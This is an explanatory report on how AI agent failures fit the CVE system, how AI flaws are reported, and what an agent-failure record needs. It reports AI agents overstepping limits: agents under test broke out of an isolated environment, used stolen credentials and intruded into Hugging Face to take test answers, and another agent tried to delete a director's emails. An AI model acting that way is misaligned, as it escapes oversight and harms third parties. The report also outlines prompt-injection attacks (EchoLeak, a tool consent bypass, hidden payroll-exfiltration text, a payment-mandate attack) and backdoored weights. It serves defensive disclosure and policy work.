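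## Which agent failures fit the CVE system

Someone who discovers that an agent leaks files or deletes mailboxes may want a CVE number for the failure, so that other users can check whether they are affected. Whether the failure gets one depends on the CVE Program's rules, last revised in August 2026, and on how the product's supplier interprets them.

### What the rules require

The first half of the CVE definition requires an exploitable weakness in a product, and the second half refers to "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The CVE Program does not explain whether the second half restates the first or widens the definition. If it widens the definition, much model misbehaviour could qualify, provided somebody treats the broken rule as a security policy.

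An earlier definition of a vulnerability, which Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* still quotes, covered only weaknesses in "computational logic (e.g., code)", which were expected to be fixed by changing code or a specification. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, don't fit that wording well. The current definition is broader and refers simply to a weakness in a product.

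Several other rules matter for AI:

- A condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Examples of impact are an attacker gaining access or a system becoming less available.
- The CNA needs reasonable evidence of the flaw, and the flaw must be public or likely to become public.
- Flaws in products that were never publicly available should not get numbers.
- A CNA may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI.

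A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number, so that people can at least discuss the problem.

The programme has been slow to produce AI-specific guidance. According to the security company Zafran, specialists in AI and vulnerabilities formed a CVE working group on the subject in August 2024. Minutes from that month, published by the CVE Program (2024), mention a blog post meant to begin a series on which AI flaws are in scope. The CVE Program (2025) reports that by January 2025 the group had surveyed its members about which cases they would give CVE numbers, with "surprisingly mixed results".

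In October 2025 the group showed the CVE Board a draft playbook for companies that release AI products. The draft covered prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The August 2026 rules mention AI only where they bar CNAs from deciding cases by type of technology, so CNAs have to apply the general rules to most AI cases.

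### Four tests

Under the CVE rules, an agent failure qualifies if an identifiable product has a weakness that an attacker can exploit, an attack would harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and an owner can fix the weakness.

CNAs should number a flaw whether or not a fix exists, so having an owner is not a formal requirement. It matters in practice because the owner is often the CNA with the first chance to assign a number. Whether two problems can be fixed separately also helps decide whether they get one number or two. The table applies the four tests to six cases.

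| Case | Product | Exploitable weakness | Harm | Owner who can fix it | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding flaw in an MCP server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes, but with no version number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under Microsoft's policy |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Yes | Disputed | Usually not | In part | Normally no |
| Tampered open weights | Yes, a specific file | Yes, if someone can show it | Depends on the use | Usually the publisher | Possibly |
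| Agent destroys data with no attacker | Yes | Not by itself | Yes | Usually | No, unless a bug or unsafe default is to blame |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Several | Several | Yes | Several | Yes for flaws in Artifactory, no for the agents' conduct |

### Flaws in an agent's tools

An MCP server is ordinary software, so a flaw in its code can get a CVE ID, as the one in mcp-remote did (CVE-2025-6514). Deciding whether to assign an ID is still easy when the attacker acts through the model, as long as the tool itself has a flaw.

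GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists an example in Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for agents. One tool runs Python code but asks a person for consent first. An attacker could write a prompt that made the agent call this tool through a second one, with a setting that skipped the consent step. The attacker's code could then run on the agent's computer. The flaw was recorded as CVE-2026-78379 under a weakness type for prompt injection. Version 0.8.5 blocks this route, though hostile prompts can still manipulate models.

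Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is also software that people install, and it has a series of flaws with CVE numbers. The security company Expel lists several of these flaws with the version that fixes each, but reports that scanning technology covers only 44% of them. A user's scan can therefore miss a flaw that already has a CVE number and a fix.

### EchoLeak and other hosted agents

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using material from a person's Microsoft 365 services. The EchoLeak flaw would have let an attacker extract sensitive data from those services without the user clicking anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not have to do anything to fix it.

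A few years earlier, a flaw like EchoLeak would probably not have received a CVE number. Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws that customers did not need to fix. In that post, Microsoft promised to number critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not need to act, citing a new CVE rule that recommends a number if a flaw could cause significant harm or requires others to act. EchoLeak met the condition about harm. Microsoft has since numbered another Copilot data leak to provide "further transparency", according to its notice, Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-42824*.

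The EchoLeak record contains little detail. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the affected version is just a hyphen, and a tag marks the product as available only as a hosted service. The weakness type is CWE-74, the broad class for injection, although CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that the more specific CWE-1427 already existed. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 because it judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and include some tampering with data. The NVD judged that neither would happen and scored it 7.5. Even so, the shared CVE identifier lets customers, journalists and researchers be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

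The same failure in another company's agent might not get a CVE number. OpenAI is also a CNA, and its policy is generally not to reserve numbers for problems on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). The CVE Program forbids a CNA to refuse a number solely because a product is in the cloud, but it recommends rather than requires numbering flaws that could do significant harm, so OpenAI has considerable freedom to decide. If OpenAI accepted that an unpublished flaw was a vulnerability but declined to number it, a finder that was also a CNA with a suitable scope could number it instead.

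A count of CVE records would therefore make Microsoft's hosted agents look less secure than OpenAI's even if both had the same flaws.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text normally fails the test of harm, because the user gains no access to anyone's data and the service keeps running. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its policy and directs reports of them to separate safety channels.

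A rule that the CVE Program clarified in August 2026 supports this. Under it, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" technique for detecting or limiting attacks should not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule does not mention language models, but training a model to refuse harmful requests is imperfect in much the same way. However, a programming mistake that kept a safety filter from ever running could qualify as a vulnerability.

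The answer also changes if the model has access to private data. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's support agent to show another customer's orders. The customer might use the same wording as a jailbreak that produces a rude poem on another site, but here it exposes confidential data, so the shop's application has a vulnerability.

OpenAI's refusal to assign a CVE ID may not be final. When a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA has announced in advance that it will not assign it an ID, a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. A Root would probably reject most jailbreaks for lack of security impact, but a few rulings on difficult cases would give other CNAs guidance that the working group's blog posts and drafts have not yet provided.

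### Tampered weights

Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download and run. An attacker could replace the weights file with a copy that behaves normally until it receives a secret phrase. The CVE rules allow, but do not require, a CNA to treat a product modified in this way as a vulnerability. A CVE number would be useful because users could check whether they had the bad file and replace it.

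If a model file runs hidden code when loaded, the CVE ID belongs to the software that loads it, according to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. If an attacker uploads a new model that was malicious from the start, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may have to refuse to assign an ID, because general-purpose malicious code does not count as a vulnerability.

Evidence can be harder to get for AI agents than for ordinary software. Anyone can compare a tampered copy with the publisher's original, but if an attacker poisoned the training data, the original is itself the bad file. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that it may be impossible to prove exactly what caused a model's behaviour. A researcher might be able to show that a phrase triggers bad output, but not that anyone planted the trigger.

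### When nobody attacks

An OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails, which threatened the integrity and availability of her data. The event by itself would not get a CVE number, because no attacker was involved and a vulnerability has to be exploitable. It belongs in an incident database.

An investigation might still find a vulnerability behind the lost emails. CNAs should assign CVE IDs to default settings that lead to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, so an agent that deletes files without asking by default might qualify. The same deletion should not qualify if the user had turned off a well-documented confirmation step. A fault in the stop button could qualify if an attacker could exploit it.

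### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) describes what happened:

1. The agents were in an isolated environment and could install packages only through Artifactory, a product made by JFrog. They found and exploited an unknown flaw in it.
2. They gained further privileges and moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access.
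3. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to find a way to run commands on its servers.
4. They took test solutions from its production database.

This incident involved several flaws, and CVE treats each flaw separately. The flaws in Artifactory pass every test. JFrog confirmed a fix, according to Fortune (2026), and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reports that several CVE records for Artifactory appeared on 27 July, and that at least three of them listed OpenAI researchers as the reporters. Neither company had confirmed which flaws the agents used.

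The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-65921*, another Artifactory record, has a severity score of 8.8 and credits a researcher at OpenAI. It lists how the flaw was discovered as "UNKNOWN". An administrator can use such a record to decide how urgently to upgrade, but might not learn from it that AI agents had been attacking the product.

Flaws in Hugging Face's own servers could get CVE numbers under the same rule that covered EchoLeak, if someone disclosed them. Weak points in OpenAI's research environment probably could not, since outsiders can't obtain or use it.

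The agents' decision to break into another company to get test answers does not qualify for a CVE record. A CVE record describes a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and the agents were the attackers. The models were also not ordinary public products. One was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never public. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running with reduced refusals for the test.

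### Is a model's behaviour a vulnerability?

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models and frameworks, argues that CVE numbers should almost never apply to models. Its case has four premises:

1. CVE exists to track separate weaknesses that somebody can fix.
2. A model that leaks training data or gives in to a hostile prompt is still performing inference as designed.
3. All models have these properties, so an entry for one model tells users nothing new.
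4. The remedies are access controls, monitoring and output filters, which belong in the application.

The premise about fixes fairly describes what makes most records useful, but the CVE rules don't require a fix. NVIDIA also describes a vulnerability as the violation of a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out the wording about security policies. That wording is the best argument for including more model behaviour.

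The claim that the model is working "as designed" is the weakest part of the case. A program with a buffer overflow also carries out its instructions as written, but it still has a vulnerability. NVIDIA's own test is whether a model has failed its *intended* function in a way that violates security. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a successful jailbreak is a failure of an intended function. NVIDIA can still argue that most jailbreaks don't violate security, which is a better reason to exclude them.

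A failure can fit the CVE system even if all models share the property behind it. Many programs have had SQL injection flaws, in which an attacker's text changes a database query, and CVE numbers each one because each program needs its own repair. Whether a model's failure fits likewise depends on whether its developer can repair that specific failure. If one version reveals a customer's address in response to a particular phrase and the next version does not, users could use a CVE number to identify the version to avoid. Numbering each model separately would be useless for a failure found in every version of every model, such as sometimes giving in to persuasion.

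NVIDIA supports its point about applications with the example of SQL injection, where the database works correctly and the fault is in the application that lets an attacker control the query. The comparison fits an agent whose developer gave it access to payroll files it did not need. But databases can keep commands and data apart, which language models can't do reliably.

The CVE rules cover flaws that come from using another product's functionality. Each vulnerable application gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and otherwise they all share one. Separate numbers make more sense for agents because developers can usually limit the damage from untrusted text, for example by giving an agent that reads strangers' emails no way to send data out. Someone who believes that no application can safely show untrusted text to a model could argue for one number covering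 all of them, the opposite of what NVIDIA wants.

### Would a new system do better?

Bieringer and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "Mind the Gap...", agree with NVIDIA that most attacks work on models in general. Unlike NVIDIA, they conclude that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". They describe seven differences between AI and ordinary software, and the table compares each with what CVE already does.

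| Difference | How CVE copes |
|---|---|
| Companies keep models and data secret, so outsiders can't easily reproduce a flaw | Microsoft could number EchoLeak without releasing its model |
| The same attacks work on many models | CWE can describe the type, and CVE the specific case |
| An attack may succeed on one query at a time, so there could be a huge number of incidents | CNAs count flaws that someone could fix separately, not successful attacks |
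| Defences are immature | A flaw can get a number without a fix |
| It is hard to trace a failure to data, weights or code | Badly, because a record has to name a product and, in time, a type or cause |
| One model has many uses, and an error may matter in only some of them | Partly, by numbering each vulnerable application |
| People confuse attacks on AI with ordinary break-ins that have the same result | A weakness type can separate them, if someone knows the cause |

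The most serious differences for CVE are in how models are used and how failures arise. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that confuses red and green, which might misidentify an apple at a supermarket checkout but could be dangerous in a self-driving car. They expect agents to make both problems worse, because an agent may combine several models and can take a harmful action after reaching a bad state, without any malicious input at that moment.

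But "doomed to fail" is too strong. The paper is mainly about reporting incidents, and CVE has never been an incident register. Bieringer and colleagues also accept that CVE is relevant to machine learning software such as TensorFlow. A new system would have to either duplicate CVE's work there or leave ordinary coding flaws to CVE and cover only the rest.

They are more convincing about disclosure. The usual delay before publication makes less sense if no complete fix is likely. They propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers can test their defences against many at once. This would suit thousands of jailbreaks much better than a separate CVE record for each.

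### Dividing the work

The middle position is to use CVE for the software around a model and something else for the model's behaviour. The CVE working group's view that most problems are in applications supports this split, and OpenAI's policy already works roughly this way. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* proposes less separation, with new AI vulnerability standards integrated into frameworks such as the CVE Program.

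The division fits five of the six cases fairly well. It fits EchoLeak less well, because the model followed hostile text and the software around it let the data out. Microsoft could reasonably assign one CVE ID to the whole failure because it owned both parts. If one company supplies the model, another the agent and a third the email connector, each can say the fault lies with someone else, and all three may refuse to assign an ID when the person who found the leak reports it.

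CVE records also have no dependable label for AI flaws, so anyone counting them has to sort the records afterwards. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to classify records from 2021 to 2025 as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI.

The larger objection is that the "something else" barely exists. OpenAI's safety channels can help OpenAI improve its models, but they don't give outsiders a shared public name for a failure. Zafran, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers. The argument is still plausible, since companies using the same model cannot easily tell whether they have reported the same behaviour.

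Still, the middle position is the best of the three. It gives administrators CVE numbers for flaws they can patch or assess, and it doesn't add every successful jailbreak to an already overloaded list. It would work much better if CVE records and behaviour reports linked to each other. For the Hugging Face incident, an administrator could then follow a link from the record of an Artifactory flaw to an account of what the agents did with it.

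### Separate numbers for AI flaws

AVID already numbers its reports, including many that have no CVE number. LVE (Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures) takes its name and idea from CVE, but had only 36 entries when Bieringer and colleagues compared such databases. AVE is another numbering scheme separate from CVE.

There is little sign that suppliers use AVE, LVE or AVID numbers. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record contains none, although it links to notices from Microsoft and Aim Security, the company that publicised the flaw. This is weak evidence, because the CVE rules discourage other identifiers in a record's description, though they allow them elsewhere. Until AI companies adopt one of these systems, as security vendors adopted CVE, a user who reads about a failure in one place will have no easy way to find it in another.

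## Reporting an AI flaw: forms, coordinators and legal protection

A catalogue can list only the flaws that people report. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many outside researchers who find a flaw in an AI system tell a single developer or nobody at all. They give no figures, but they offer two explanations: researchers lack legal protection, and there is no system for passing a finding on to everyone it affects. Their post introduces *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, including people from Google, Microsoft and the bug bounty company HackerOne. (A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw.)

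Outside testing is useful because a developer can't foresee every use of its product, such as which files an office will let a model open or which web pages the model will read there. There are also more outsiders, and they have no stake in a favourable result. Longpre and colleagues, who designed the FLARE-AI reporting form, cite research showing that outside disclosure led makers of ordinary software to release patches much faster. The benefit may be smaller for AI flaws that have no complete fix.

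Longpre and Appel want finders to use a standard report that covers the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, the report should also include how often the bad output appears. The frequency matters because models don't behave the same way every time. If an agent leaks a file in 14% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will pass all five of five tests about 47% of the time (0.86⁵). A developer who ran only five tests might therefore close a valid report.

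Organisers tested this kind of reporting at the DEF CON security conference in 2024. Participants received a description of what a model was meant to do, filed reports with statistics, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The event showed that the process can work when the organisers have prepared for it, but reporting a flaw to a company that isn't expecting one is harder.

### Safe harbour

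A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and either ban could be read broadly enough to cover a safety test. Longpre and Appel therefore ask AI companies to offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. The promise would apply unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken the company's testing rules.

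This would remove one reason not to report a flaw, but each company can promise only for itself. Suppose a researcher puts hidden instructions on a web page, and an office agent follows them by sending a dummy payroll file through another company's email service. A promise from the agent's developer would not stop the email company from suing, and neither company can prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges. Companies also write their own testing rules, so a company could offer safe harbour and still exclude the tests it least wants people to run.

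Bug bounties have a similar scope problem. Longpre and Appel found that AI companies often limited them to security flaws, and called for programmes that also accept safety problems. OpenAI has since opened one. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that it accepts problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, and that staff may move a report between the safety and security programmes. A report sent to the wrong programme can therefore still reach the right one.

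### One flaw, many recipients

Several companies could reduce the risk of the payroll leak. The model's developer could train it to resist hidden instructions, the agent's builder could block access to payroll files, and the email provider could require a person to approve messages to new addresses. Other models may follow the same hidden text. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable". Someone who finds one often can't tell which products contain an affected model.

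According to FLARE-AI's survey, a researcher who wanted to report one flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center had to fill in at least 30 required fields on four different forms.

The finder may also have agreed to keep the details confidential. OpenAI asks finders not to "share or publicize" them while it works on a fix, and says it will keep the report within OpenAI and "relevant partners". This is a normal request for a flaw in one company's product. But a finder who followed it literally could not warn the agent's builder or the developer of another affected model, and would have to rely on OpenAI to do so.

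Even if everyone gets the report, somebody has to agree a publication date with them. If one developer publishes the flaw after 30 days and another needs 90 days to fix it, attackers have 60 days to use the published details against the second developer's customers.

Longpre and Appel propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports, send them to developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies, and publish them after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it. CERT already coordinates disclosure among multiple suppliers of ordinary software, and it also accepts reports about AI systems.

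### What is wrong with the existing forms

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI after comparing twelve reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They found five recurring problems:

| Problem | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find and poorly explained | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports |
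| Scope is unclear and categories don't match | Two OpenAI channels could cover the same problem. Databases used different lists of harms |
| Forms ask for different information | The number of fields ranged from 7 to 53. Most forms asked only for the model's name, or left other details to free text |
| Recipients rarely share reports | There was little evidence that AI developers published reports or passed them to competitors |
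| Few forms deal with illegal material | Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence |

The third problem slows repairs. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A developer who knows only that "Claude" leaked a file has to test many combinations of these.

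The survey covered prominent systems, not a representative sample, so its counts don't describe the whole field. The OECD's entry, one of the twelve, was a reporting framework without a public form.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. The researchers changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded as though the reporter was admitting to something. Academics pointed out that flattery from a chatbot might do little harm to one person but a lot across a whole society, so the form now asks about individual and societal harm separately.

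### A payroll leak goes through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI accepts any kind of AI flaw or incident, and starts with three yes-or-no questions. One asks about child sexual abuse material. If the answer is yes, the form blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two ask whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Together they lead to four types of report, which for the payroll agent could work out like this:

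| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | No bad intent involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident: hidden text made the agent send out the payroll file | Real-world incident: the agent attached the payroll file to an email by mistake |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability: a researcher made the agent send out a dummy file | Hazard: the agent picks attachments carelessly but has not yet sent a private one |

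Suppose a researcher found the leak with a dummy file, so nobody has come to harm. The form's eight steps amount to this process:

1. The researcher answers the opening questions, which lead to a vulnerability report. The form now shows questions about what an attacker would need and want.
2. The researcher names the agent, its version and the model behind it, or selects "unknown". Contact details are optional.
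3. The researcher selects the kinds of harm and describes the flaw. The form displays the policies of the companies involved, to help identify any that the agent has violated.
4. The researcher can add the test web page, the steps to reproduce the leak, how often it happened and any plan to publish.
5. The form creates a file that other software can read. The researcher can download it and stop there, or choose from dozens of suggested recipients.

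Only six fields are required, while the longest version has about 30. The file can be converted to the formats that CERT, the AVID database and the CVE Program use, but a CNA still has to decide whether the flaw qualifies for a CVE number.

The routing depends on what the reporter enters. If the researcher doesn't know which model runs the agent, the form has no basis for suggesting that model's developer, and it could miss the email provider in the same way. Reporters can also easily enter the wrong details. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. OpenAI would receive the report either way, but a similar mistake involving two companies could send it to the wrong one. The sample also says real-world harm has occurred, although it describes what looks like a research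 demonstration.

Longpre and colleagues leave AI supply chains to future work. In these chains, a flaw in one company's component can spread to another's product. Many agent flaws spread this way, so FLARE-AI currently works best when the finder already knows whom to tell.

FLARE-AI also isn't a catalogue, because by default it doesn't store reports. Each report has its own identifier, which could help recipients recognise that they have the same document. But, as with GCVE's independent authorities, two reports of the same leak will have different identifiers. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports could flood the system and suggested using software to detect them. Without a central store to search, each recipient would have to detect them alone.

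### Will easier reporting help?

Security researchers tried early versions of the form by filing reports on real flaws they had already found. Their tests uncovered confusing terms and missing options, which the designers fixed. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster assessment or better coordination. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, though the paper gives no example of a flaw that a company fixed because of a FLARE-AI report. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe.

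More reports could make things worse if many of them are wrong. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said at DEF CON in August 2026 that the first four months of the year were full of "AI slop", meaning inaccurate reports written by AI (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Later reports were mostly valid, but the bad ones had become so convincing that making a fix could be quicker than checking the claim. A form that sends one report to ten organisations saves the finder nine submissions, but it can also leave ten teams investigating the same false report.

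This is a reason to check reports before distributing them widely. FLARE-AI automates the delivery work that Longpre and Appel wanted a coordination centre to do, but it doesn't supply staff to decide whether a report is sound, who else the flaw affects and when to publish.

### Which AI companies can assign CVE numbers

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. Johannes Clos of ENISA said he would welcome them as CNAs (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). Some were already taking part, and Google and Microsoft had been CNAs for years. The table adds four more organisations. Its sources are announcements by HiddenLayer (2023) and the Cloud Security Alliance, OpenAI's policy, and an article by Callahan (2026) on Anthropic.

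| Organisation | CNA status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, an AI security company | Since December 2023 | Includes newly found flaws in other companies' software |
| OpenAI | By November 2025 | Flaws in its own products that outsiders report |
| Anthropic | Since July 2026 | Software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes |
| Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | By 2026 | At first, only its own software tools |

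A company with a wide scope may still not number every flaw within it. OpenAI numbers only flaws that are exploitable and "important", and it rules out misconfigurations. If the payroll leak happened because a customer gave the agent too much access, OpenAI could treat it as a misconfiguration and decline to number it.

HiddenLayer is the most useful of the four to someone who finds a flaw in another company's agent, because its scope extends beyond its own products. The supplier's own CNA is still the first contact for a report.

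#### The pilot for flaws that AI finds

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had temporary permission to assign CVE IDs to flaws that their models find in certain software, AI or otherwise. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions for the six-month trial. A person has to validate each finding, and the company has to check for duplicates and should propose a fix where feasible.

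The AI companies may not assign a number if the product's supplier is a CNA. Other suppliers can choose a CNA, but if none has assigned a number and published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may do so. A volunteer who received a report on Friday evening could see the flaw published on Monday evening. Under the pilot, the companies should also avoid exposing users to unfixed flaws where they can, so they should often wait longer, but suppliers have no guaranteed minimum time to make a fix.

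In August 2026 the CVE Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within the existing rules for CNAs and asked a small group to review questions about scope, duplicate findings and credit. These questions would also matter for agent flaws, since two companies' models could find the same leak on the same day.

#### The CSAI Foundation

The Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation, which works on AI risk, has a plan closer to what agents need. It is organising projects with existing CNAs on "agentic-specific vulnerability coordination" and on gaps in CVE and the NVD. But under its initial scope as a CNA, the Alliance can't assign a CVE number to a leak in someone else's agent. For now, it could contribute mainly by helping the companies involved agree on who should assign one.

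### What the law makes companies report

The reporting described so far is mostly voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical care, to tell national authorities about serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time in the most serious cases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

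California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

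The payroll leak would not meet California's definition. In the EU it might count as a breach of fundamental rights, which include data protection, but an agent that summarises web pages would not normally be a high-risk system. Using FLARE-AI wouldn't fulfil either duty, because it doesn't prepare reports for regulators.

Even when a company has to report, the public may learn little. The AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information and doesn't create a public register of incidents. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers won't be able to identify which agent to stop using.

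## What a record of an agent failure must contain

A record of the payroll leak would need more information than the record of CVE-2025-6514, the flaw in mcp-remote. Both would include a number, dates, a description and the finder's name. The table shows where they differ.

| What a user needs to know | mcp-remote | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | The supplier may change the model and keep its name |
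| How to reproduce the flaw | Send a crafted server reply | Use hidden text that works on some attempts and fails on others |
| Affected product | One npm package | A model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions |
| Fix | Version 0.1.16 | Perhaps a filter that makes the leak rarer |
| Severity | 9.6 | Depends on which files the agent can open and where it can send them |

### Versions that change without notice

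A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can replace the model, edit its instructions or tighten a filter overnight without changing the product's name. If a tester finds a leak on Monday and can't repeat it on Tuesday, the supplier may have fixed something, or the different result may be due to chance.

Bieringer and colleagues want reports to give the model's exact identifier, such as a version number. They point out that the reporter, who may be an ordinary user, must be able to see it. If the supplier does not show one, the record can at least give the time of each test and how the tester reached the model, because a website and a programming interface may give the model different instructions.

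The record would then list the dates on which someone saw the flaw. These dates are less useful than a version range, since a customer can't tell from them whether the agent was safe the week before. Suppliers could solve most of the problem by displaying a build number that changes whenever they change any part of the system.

### Three successes in 20 trials

A record of an agent failure needs to state how many times the attack was tried and how many times it worked, because a percentage alone doesn't show how few trials it may be based on. A CVE record has no field for how often an attack works, and for most software it doesn't need one.

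Suppose the hidden text works in 3 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible rates. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.15 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192 = 0.206
- margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × √0.00878 ÷ 1.192 = 0.154

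The range runs from about 5% to 36%, so the agent might leak the file once in 20 attempts or more than once in three. With 30 successes in 200 trials, the observed rate is still 15%, but the range narrows to between 11% and 21%.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether an update helped. If the true rate stays at 15%, a second set of 20 trials will produce one success or none about 18% of the time, which a supplier could easily mistake for an improvement.

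The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. If the tester tried ten wordings twice each, one wording may work nearly always while most of the others never work. An attacker would use the wording that works, so the record should give separate results for each one.

The record also has to define success. This is easy for the payroll leak, where success can mean that a dummy file arrives at a test address. If the failure is a misleading summary, a person or a machine has to judge it, and judges disagree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 published papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between judges that corrects for chance. A record should therefore name the judge and say how often a second judge agreed.

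In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts rate repeatability from 1 to 10, alongside severity, breadth and novelty. Raw counts are more useful in a catalogue because a reader can calculate a rating from "3 of 20" but can't recover the counts from a rating.

### A flaw in the combination

An agent can fail even if no single part of it is clearly broken. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, describes a user who asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. A second agent is supposed to warn the user if the payment authority goes beyond the request. The attack needs three things:

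1. An update to the second agent's prompt lets it accept a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that the purchase may need authority for up to $80.
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee, and the shopping agent turns this into permission to pay anyone up to $80.

The user gets no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera. If any one of these is missing, the attack fails. The model may not have changed, so a record that listed only the model would lead people to look for the fault in the wrong place.

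The record therefore needs a configuration field that lists the model, instructions, tools and permissions, with a version for each. *Beyond the Mandate* recommends that developers treat prompts, thresholds and tool permissions as parts of a release and record the origin of every change. Bieringer and colleagues would add the guardrails (the filters and checks around a model) and what happens when one is triggered. A company that won't publish its instructions could still publish a revision number for them.

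A tester can find out which parts matter by changing them one at a time. If the payroll leak continues with a different model but stops when the tester removes the agent's email tool, other customers know to check the email tool first.

### When is it fixed?

A new filter might cut the leak rate from 15% to 1%. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Neither "fixed" nor "unfixed" would describe this flaw accurately, because the filter reduces the risk but leaves customers exposed.

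The status field should instead give the rate after the change, the threshold that counts as fixed, and the date of the test. The threshold depends on the harm, since a company can tolerate an occasional rude reply much better than an occasional payroll leak. The threshold also determines how much testing the supplier has to do. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without a leak.

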